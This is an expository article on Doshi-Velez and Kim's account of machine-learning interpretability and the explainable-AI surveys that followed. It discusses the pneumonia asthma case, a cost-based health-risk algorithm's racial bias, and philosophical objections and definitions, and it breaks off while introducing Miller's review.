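# Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of interpretability and the surveys of explainable AI that followed

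## Background: opaque models and the demand for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do. It is needed because many accurate systems are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they turn input into output, either because the process is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Banks, courts and hospitals use computer models in decisions about people, and those who rely on the decisions or are affected by them may want to know how a model reached its answer.

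In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked when a model needs to be interpretable and how to test a claim that it is. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human. Later surveys of explainable AI adopted much of their vocabulary.

### Readable and unreadable models

Suppose a hospital wants to know which pneumonia patients it can safely treat at home. For each past patient, it has a record of the outcome and of some facts noted on arrival, called *features*, such as age, breathing rate and blood pressure. A *classifier* is a procedure that takes a patient's features and returns a class, here "low risk" or "high risk", often by computing a probability and applying a cut-off. To *train* the classifier, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the recorded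 outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody chooses those numbers by hand, so it can take some work to understand what they do.

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With weights invented for the purpose:

risk score = −6 + 0.05 × age + 1.2 × fast breathing + 1.8 × low blood pressure

Fast breathing and low blood pressure each count as 1 if the patient has them and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, the usual form of this model in medicine, converts a score *s* into a probability by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). An 80-year-old who breathes fast scores −0.8, which gives a 31% chance of dying. With normal breathing, the same patient scores −2, which gives a 12% chance. Anyone can see that fast breathing adds 1.2 to the score of any patient who has it.

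A *decision tree* is a series of questions. For example, the first question in a tree that predicts a patient's risk might be whether the patient's blood pressure is low. If it is, the tree classifies the patient as high risk. If it isn't, the next question is whether the patient is over 65. Patients who aren't are classified as low risk, and for those who are, the next question is whether they breathe fast. If the tree is small, a reader can trace any patient's path through it.

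A *neural network* puts a layer of intermediate units between the features and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the features and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. The output is a weighted sum of the units' values, passed through another such curve. Even a network with three features and two units needs eleven numbers, and none of them alone gives the effect of age. If greater age pushes one unit up and the other down, and both units raise the risk, then whether ten more years raise or lower the predicted risk depends on how steep each curve is for this patient, which in turn depends on the patient's breathing and blood pressure.

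Real networks are much larger. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained a network on hospital records. It had 63 inputs, eight intermediate units and about 600 weights. They counted its black-box nature as a weakness because it was hard to see what the network had learned and hard to build in medical knowledge that the data lacked.

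### The pneumonia case

Cooper and colleagues worked on a real version of the hospital's problem. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and treating mild cases at home would be cheaper and more comfortable. The team, drawn mainly from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died.

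The researchers trained eight kinds of model on data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their main measure was the death rate among patients whom a model predicted would survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other on it. The models differed far more in size. The smallest had ten adjustable numbers, few enough for a doctor to work through on paper.

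One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, gave examples of its rules. One labels a patient low risk if they are under 23 and have a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, and another labels a patient high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. They also showed that accuracy alone was a poor guide. When the program weighted both kinds of error equally, it classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it did so by labelling nearly everyone low risk, and about one in ten of those patients had died. When a missed death counted thirty times as much as a needless admission, the program labelled only 35% of patients low risk, and 1% of those patients had died. This was the result the clinicians wanted,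 although accuracy had fallen to 45%.

Neither of these papers reports the rule that later made the project famous. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, described it in print two decades later. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalled that the rule turned up one night and that the team raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting.

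The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to admit asthmatic patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. These patients also watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Early, aggressive treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule therefore described the records accurately, but following it would be dangerous because a hospital would send home patients whom intensive care had been saving.

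More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so asthmatics in the test set survived too, and a model that rated them low risk scored well. Cooper and colleagues had stated the faulty assumption in writing. Because their data covered only people in hospital, they had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying there would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have avoided the problem, but the team rejected this as unethical.

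The neural network was the most accurate model in Caruana's account, and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. On one pneumonia dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The team chose not to use the network on patients and used logistic regression instead.

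Caruana and colleagues explain that the team knew several ways to fix the network's handling of asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but worried about what other patterns it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually prompt care, the network might predict a lower risk for pregnant patients, and nobody would discover this by inspecting it. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

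The asthma story has a weakness as evidence, because no one looked inside the network and found the pattern there. The team inferred it from the rule learner's result. Later work makes the inference more plausible. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using a *generalized additive model*, which replaces each single weight of a linear model with a curve that a person can inspect, and adds a few terms for pairs of features. They found the asthma pattern again, along with others that the rules had not shown. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. If the network had also learned these patterns, a team that fixed only asthma would have deployed it with the others intact.

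Caruana also points out that whether to keep the asthma term depends on how the model will be used, which bears directly on Doshi-Velez and Kim's later argument. An insurer forecasting deaths and costs should keep the term, because asthmatics who get their usual care do die less often, but a hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it. The model's accuracy on past records doesn't show which of these uses it is right for.

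### The field in 2016 and 2017

By the mid-2010s, neural networks with many layers had become the leading method for recognising images and speech, and worry about unreadable models had spread well beyond medicine. The largest organised response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. DARPA wanted to help the "end user" who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program has flagged some activity for investigation, or a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous vehicle on future missions. It wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems they worked with.

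DARPA attributed the problem partly to the success of machine learning. Early AI programs reasoned by logical steps over symbols that a person could largely read, so they could print a trace of those steps as an explanation, but they were expensive and brittle. The machine-learning methods that replaced them worked better but provided less explanation. DARPA's call outlined three approaches: change deep networks so that they learn more explainable features; develop other kinds of model that are readable from the start; or treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation of it by experimenting with its inputs and outputs.

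DARPA stated outright the programme's assumption that there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress briefing by the programme's manager, included a chart with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The explainability axis was labelled "notional", so the chart illustrated the assumption without providing measurements to support it. The pneumonia data fit the assumption badly. Caruana and colleagues' additive model reached an AUC of 0.857 on that data, slightly above two less readable methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). On a much larger set of hospital readmissions, it practically tied with boosted trees.

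Work under the programme began in May 2017 and was scheduled to last four years. DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Gunning summarised the aim as a set of questions a user might ask a system, among them "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The planned measures included whether users liked an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do next, and whether their own decisions improved.

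The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 to apply from 2018, added some urgency to the demand for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim took it to create a "right to explanation" for people significantly affected by an algorithm's decisions, though others dispute that reading.

Meanwhile, research on interpretability was growing faster than agreement on what the term meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning over the previous five years. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically, absent further explanation", and questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

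Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers in this literature supported claims of interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, to be interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

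Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in this standard. People are the right judges of what people can understand, and a short rule list does look clearer than 600 weights. But the standard doesn't show whether all models in an approved class are equally interpretable. It also doesn't help anyone compare a model that uses few features with one that works from a few typical examples, or decide whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of interpretability.

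The pneumonia project shows the limits of labeling a whole class of models interpretable. Everyone involved regarded the rule learner as the readable method, and one of its rules did reveal the asthma problem. But the rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested contained between 90 and 427 rules, 204 on average, and the program used a weighted vote when rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient. A doctor could check any single rule at a glance but would have struggled to explain why a particular patient was rated high risk.

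### The paper and the surveys after it

Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard University, and Kim is a researcher at Google. Both had already built models meant for people to read, and in 2015 they had published together on choosing features that a person can interpret. They posted their paper online in February 2017 as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. In March they changed the title to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which most later authors use when citing it. A revised version came out under another new title in 2018, as the first chapter of a Springer collection, *Explainable and Interpretable Models in Computer Vision and Machine Learning*.

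The paper is short, and it presents no experiments of its own. Its authors called it a review whose purpose was to "chart a path" towards a definition of interpretability and rigorous ways to evaluate it. The main surveys of explanation methods began to appear a year later:

- 2018: Guidotti and colleagues, *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*; Adadi and Berrada, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*; Gilpin and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*
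- 2019: Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, *Machine Learning Interpretability*
- 2020: Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, first posted online in 2019
- 2021: Linardatos and colleagues, *Explainable AI*
- 2023: Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*

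## When an explanation is needed: the argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think that every machine-learning system needs to be interpretable. They think a system needs it when its designers have left something important out of the problem they gave the computer, and had no way of putting it in. They call this condition *incompleteness*. The argument takes them about a page, and its steps run like this:

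1. People want some systems to meet criteria, such as safety and fairness, that nobody can write down in full.
2. A computer can optimise only what its designers have written down, and a test can measure only that. A system may therefore do well in training and testing and still fail a criterion that people care about.
3. An explanation of how the system reaches its outputs lets a person see the effects of the gap.
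4. So where such a gap matters, people need an explanation.

For the first step, Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car would have to pass to be safe, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. The pneumonia models illustrate the second step, since testing them on more hospital records didn't expose the asthma problem.

The third step relies on the reader to supply the missing criterion, as the doctors did in the asthma case, because the explanation doesn't contain it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also claim less here than the conclusion requires. They write that explanations are one of the ways to make the effects of a gap visible, which leaves room for others. The conclusion that people need an explanation follows only if the other ways fail or require too many resources, and most of the later dispute is about whether they do.

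Doshi-Velez and Kim also concede that fairness and privacy researchers have formally defined parts of their criteria, and that rigorous work has followed without any need for interpretability. On this account, the need for explanation shrinks as people get better at defining what they want.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness, which means that something has been left out of the problem's formulation. Their example of uncertainty is a missile whose position a defence system estimates by combining several measurements. Engineers can calculate how uncertain that estimate is.

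Suppose, with invented numbers, that one radar puts the missile at 100 km with a typical error of 2 km, and another puts it at 103 km with a typical error of 1 km. The standard method weights each reading by one over its squared error:

(100/4 + 103/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 102.4 km

The combined error is the square root of 1 / (1/4 + 1/1), or about 0.9 km. The operators don't know exactly where the missile is, but they know roughly how wrong they are likely to be, and further readings will reduce the error.

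Now suppose that both radars share an unknown fault that makes them read 5 km too far. The formula still gives 102.4 km, give or take 0.9. More readings would shrink the stated error but leave the estimate 5 km too high. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly distinguish the variance produced by a small data set or a limited sensor, which statisticians can quantify, from the bias produced by incompleteness, which they can't.

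Some gaps count as incompleteness only until somebody asks the right question. For example, once an engineer thinks of checking the radars against a known target, they can measure the error the fault causes and subtract it.

### Five scenarios

Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such gaps in five situations, one of which is scientific understanding. A scientist wants knowledge, but nobody has defined knowledge completely enough for a computer to maximise it, so the scientist asks for explanations and tries to turn them into knowledge. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from drug discovery, where researchers use explanation methods to find which regions of a genetic sequence seem responsible for some behaviour, such as producing a protein. This gives the researchers a hypothesis to test in the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that the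 connection is real.

Engineers cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe by testing it in every situation, because there are too many. If the car's surroundings varied in only thirty yes-or-no ways (rain or no rain, cyclist or no cyclist), there would be more than a billion combinations, and testing one every second would take 34 years. Real roads vary far more than that, and engineers may also fail to recognise some bad outputs when they see them.

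Doshi-Velez and Kim's ethics example is a lender who wants a fair classifier for loan applications but whose idea of fairness is too abstract to encode. Even a lender who protects particular groups by a formal rule may not anticipate every bias. The paper mentions word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. These picked up gender bias from the data, and people noticed it only afterwards.

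Mismatched objectives arise when the computer optimises a measurable proxy for the real goal. A clinical system might pick the treatment that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. An automotive engineer might train a model to predict engine failures when the real aim is to learn how to build a better car.

The last scenario is a trade-off between objectives, such as privacy and non-discrimination. A lender that never records its customers' race protects their privacy, but then has trouble checking whether it treats them equally. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that even if designers specify both aims fully, they may not know how one trades off against the other, and people may have to decide case by case. This scenario fits the definition of incompleteness less well than the other four, because each aim may be measurable and only their relative weight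 is missing. The pneumonia researchers had to choose such a weight when they compared missed deaths with needless admissions. For that choice, a table showing how each setting affects both aims is probably more useful than an explanation of how the model reached a prediction.

### Two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system doesn't need explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it, even if it isn't perfect. They give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples and say that all three work without human intervention, but they don't say which condition each one meets.

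Postal sorting meets both conditions for doing without an explanation. The computer has to read the digits on an envelope, anyone can check whether it read them correctly, and a mistake usually just delays a letter. The problem is also almost completely specified, so an explanation would reveal little that the specification had missed.

Ad servers are a poor example of a system that needs no explanation. Presumably they qualify as low stakes because one badly chosen ad does little harm. But *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a health-care algorithm, cites two findings that predate Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. Women were less likely than men to see ads for highly paid jobs, and searches for distinctively Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up ads for arrest records. Harm of this kind builds up over many small decisions.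 In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (2021), Kim and Doshi-Velez wrote that targeted ads and news were so new that the public had not yet agreed on what to allow. If so, ad serving is an incompletely specified problem with real consequences, and by their own account such problems call for explanation.

Aircraft collision avoidance is high stakes, so only its track record can exempt it from needing an explanation. The exemption looks sound, but it depends on institutions as much as on the software. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that the airline industry has established safety guidelines and tests, but that these sometimes prove incomplete or get subverted. Their description of the system as working "without human intervention" is also doubtful. The system advises a manoeuvre, which the pilot usually flies, and elsewhere they cite collision avoidance as a system that has won the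 confidence of its human users.

The statistician Roger Peng raised a broader doubt about exemptions within days of the paper's appearance, in *When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017). He accepted that nobody much cares how Netflix picks a film as long as they like it, whereas a study of air pollution and lung cancer may need a model that people can interpret. But he expected this division to disappear. Lack of interpretability is fine, he wrote, "until it's not", because the people who have to repair a failed system need to know what they can change in it. A system exempted in advance may therefore turn out to need interpretability if it fails unexpectedly.

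Peng gives a separate reason for wanting explanations, since his point is about repair and Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is about detection. He also predicted that interpretability would develop in the same way as reproducibility, the norm that other scientists should be able to rerun a study's analysis. Scientists once thought that only some studies needed to be reproducible, but that distinction has been fading. The comparison is imperfect because publishing data and code doesn't change a study's result, whereas requiring interpretability can change which model people use, and sometimes how accurate it is.

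### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a clear case of a mismatched objective. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

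This algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to identify patients with high health needs. Insurance data don't contain a variable for need, so the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

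Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to medical records. They then checked the scores for *calibration*, which means asking whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. Writing R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, a calibrated score satisfies:

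E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

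Both results can hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. The researchers suggest several causes, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to a doctor, reduced trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

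To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by repeatedly swapping a healthier White patient above the threshold for a sicker Black patient below it. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Human review did little to close the gap. Doctors considered everyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

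The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows the share of all costs and illness that fell to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
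|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost and illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Someone who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice mattered so much.

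When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Training the same model on a combination of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

An audit of outcomes exposed this gap. The researchers compared scores with what later happened to patients, without having to follow the model's reasoning. An explanation of the model might well have missed the problem. A perfect explanation of one patient's high score might list last year's bills, two hospital stays and a diagnosis of heart failure. Each reason looks sensible, but none mentions race or reveals the care that another patient needed and never got. More generally, *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine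 Learning* (2023) argues that harmless-looking variables can carry information about a sensitive one through complex relationships, so knowing exactly how a model uses them isn't enough to certify that it is fair.

The system's designers had trained it to predict cost, and knowing this did help to explain the disparity. A person could learn about this design choice without seeing the system's weights. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue for this kind of openness in *Transparency as design publicity*. They want developers to state an algorithm's goal and provide a measure of how well it achieves that goal, and they warn that explanations of individual decisions can mislead the public about a model.

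The case therefore supports the first two steps of the argument but limits the third. The designers left out something important, and neither training nor the usual tests revealed it. But people did not use explanations to find or fix the gap.

In the asthma case, a readable rule exposed the danger. An audit of outcomes could not have, because the team had no records of patients treated at home. Obermeyer and colleagues had health records to compare with the scores, and they already had a question about race. An audit works if somebody has recorded the missing quantity and thinks to look at it. An explanation is more useful when either condition fails.

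### Objections and replies

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for it generally want something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Other methods can often achieve those aims, so Krishnan thinks the usual framing is wrong to treat interpretability as the problem when it is only one possible solution.

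Krishnan also questions whether explaining how a model works would give people the justification they want. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, reports a comparison with asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. The health-risk algorithm fits her argument well, since the researchers pursued fairness directly by measuring it and changing what the model predicted.

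Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They say interpretability may be valuable in itself and may also be an all-purpose means, like money. The comparison is helpful because people hold money partly to meet needs they can't foresee. When Krishnan advises pursuing the ends directly, she assumes that people can say what the ends are. According to the first step of the incompleteness argument, they can't always do so.

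Madsen and colleagues reply, more practically, that using a fairness metric requires knowing which attribute to measure, and organisations often can't obtain data on race or disability. An explanation can raise a concern without such data, for instance by showing that a hiring model gives weight to the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". Other biases involve no protected group. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that wanted people to enter patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience, a bias nobody would have designed a metric for in advance. Because this example comes from an investigation of hiring, it is better evidence that metrics miss some biases than that explanation methods find them.

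Kim and Doshi-Velez later took a position close to a compromise, listing interpretability in 2021 as one of several means of accountability. Another is to monitor a system's results, which requires no understanding of the model and can catch small disparities in loan decisions that a person reading explanations might miss. Designers can also build in guarantees, such as that a higher income always raises a credit score. But someone must usually decide in advance what data to collect for monitoring, so it may not reveal that a system serves some unexpected group badly. It also may not show why a problem is occurring.

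A different objection, from medicine, is that demanding explanations can lead to patients' deaths. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. By contrast, a plausible theory led surgeons to remove as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should test a model carefully for one specific task, use it only for that task, and prefer the more accurate model even if nobody can understand how it works. The error in the asthma case would then be using a model for a decision that nobody had tested it on.

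Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have said preferring interpretable models may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit from a prediction only if they and their doctors interpret it well, so preferring accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice.

The comparison to drugs also has a problem. A good drug trial assigns treatment at random and measures the outcome that doctors care about, such as survival, but tests of algorithms often measure something easier. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the accuracy of the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. That algorithm was also trained to predict cost, so both its training and the test missed the difference between cost and health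 needs. The medical objection is convincing where a trial measures the right outcome, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for a good track record already covers that case.

More recent writers have tended to narrow the demand for explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. This is in tension with Doshi-Velez and Kim's three examples of systems that need no explanation, which they grouped together because no human intervenes. A doctor who checks a model's advice against other evidence provides a safeguard that an autonomous system lacks.

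Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. They separate the reasons that produced a decision from the reasons that would justify it. An appeals court examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what moved the judge. They argue that people can similarly trust a reliable model if there is a good enough ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

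To show that understanding isn't sufficient, they imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would destroy trust in it. That is true, but the example also supports Doshi-Velez and Kim, because anyone who could read the algorithm would find the fault immediately. Finding it from outcomes would require a record of what each patient drove.

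## Interpretability defined by purpose and audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it is able "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took the wording from Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret" and added only "to a human". They conceded that nobody yet had a formal definition of explanation, and hoped to derive working definitions from experiments.

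The definition doesn't specify which human has to understand the model or for what purpose, and whether the model is interpretable depends on both. A statistician can calculate a patient's risk from the pneumonia team's logistic regression but may not know why its weight on asthma is negative. A doctor may be able to explain the weight without being able to do the calculation.

### Why one property isn't enough

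The incompleteness argument suggests that purpose matters, because a useful explanation has to help people find what the designers left out, and that varies from case to case. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that people may need different explanations depending on how large the gap is and whether it lies in the inputs, the costs, the model's structure or the way it learns. For self-driving cars, one person may be generally curious about how the cars make decisions, while another wants to check a list of exact cases, such as sensor readings that make a car leave the road by 10 cm.

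Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three other factors that might matter. A user may want a local explanation of one decision or a global account of the whole model. The user may have a minute at a bedside or several days in a laboratory. Users also differ in background. An expert might prefer a larger model if it confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist mainly wants to know whether decisions are ethical.

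Lipton had come to a similar view in 2016. He argued that people ask for interpretability when the score a model is trained to maximise doesn't match what they care about in real use. He found five motives in the literature:

- **Trust.** If this means confidence that a model will perform well, accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it.
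- **Causality.** Researchers hope that a model's patterns will suggest causes that they can then test by experiment.
- **Transferability.** People want a model to keep working when conditions change. Lipton's examples include the asthma case.
- **Informativeness.** A model can help a human decision-maker by providing more than a bare answer, for instance by pointing to similar past cases.
- **Fair and ethical decisions.** People want to check a decision for discrimination and to be able to contest it.

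These motives can conflict. The credit-scoring company FICO builds its scores with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and keeping their spending the same, which makes them no better able to repay. An explanation that shows applicants how to raise their scores informs them, but it may make the scores worse at predicting who will repay.

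Lipton also found that people mean several things when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will settle on a single solution. A very deep decision tree may be decomposable but too large to simulate. A linear model has a well-understood training procedure, but its weights can be misleading. The weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

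He concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should state which definition they are using. For a post hoc explanation, they should also state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

### Can an explanation be good in general?

Doshi-Velez and Kim are less consistent about purpose when they discuss experiments with lay people on simplified tasks. They ask how to judge an explanation without a specific end goal, and write that evaluation should ideally depend "only on the quality of the explanation". This is partly sensible, because they want a clear explanation of a wrong prediction to count as a good one. But if people's needs vary with the task and their expertise, there may be no single quality to measure.

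Another proposal in the paper offers a way to find out. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a score in each cell for how well people did the task with that method's help. A statistical technique called matrix factorisation could then look for a few underlying factors that account for the scores. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the table looks like this:

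| Task | Short reason for one patient's score | Full list of the model's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor deciding at the bedside | 8 | 2 |
| Auditor looking for bias | 3 | 9 |

If each method had a single quality *q*, and each task only scaled it by a weight *w*, every score would equal *w* × *q*, and the ratio between the two columns would be the same in both rows. The ratio is 4 for the doctor and 1/3 for the auditor, so at least two factors are needed to explain the scores.

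Doshi-Velez and Kim expected to find several factors and suggested isolating each one in simplified experiments. Their remark about quality therefore makes most sense when applied to one kind of task and one kind of reader. But they didn't add that restriction or include the audience in their definition.

### Adding the audience

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, split interpretability into three requirements. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation has *relevancy* if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". They note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomics model, though these interpretations should be consistent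 with one another.

Only relevancy depends on the audience. Descriptive accuracy measures how well an interpretation matches the model, so readers' approval can't make an inaccurate interpretation accurate. Murdoch and colleagues also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when its developers retrain it on slightly different data.

Their definition also differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's in its aim, which is to learn about the world as well as about the model. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data, and they warn that these relationships are generally not causal. The asthma rule, for instance, did not mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

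In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept the 2017 definition of interpretability almost word for word and wrote a new one for *explainability*. They regard interpretability as a passive property of a model, and explainability as something the model or its developers actively do. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they started from a dictionary, which defined an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. They argued that both the right details and the clarity of the result depend on the audience. Their definition of explainability therefore begins "Given a certain audience" and refers to the details and reasons a model produces to make its functioning clear to that audience.

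The survey's own definition, unlike that of Murdoch and colleagues, doesn't explicitly require those reasons to be the ones the model used. The survey also lists an older definition that does, requiring an explanation to be both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker.

Later definitions sometimes leave the audience unspecified again. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) cites Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for a definition of explainability as the degree to which "a human" can understand the reasons for a system's decisions. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition, this one does not specify which human, although the 2025 paper discusses at length what different groups want.

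### The same person can need different explanations

Even one person may need different explanations of the same decision, depending on what they expected instead. This is one of the main findings that Miller took from philosophy and psychology in his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019). *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) quotes his definition, which equates interpretability with how well an observer can "understand the cause of a decision". But people rarely ask for the whole cause. They ask why one thing happened rather than the alternative they expected, which Miller calls the *foil*.

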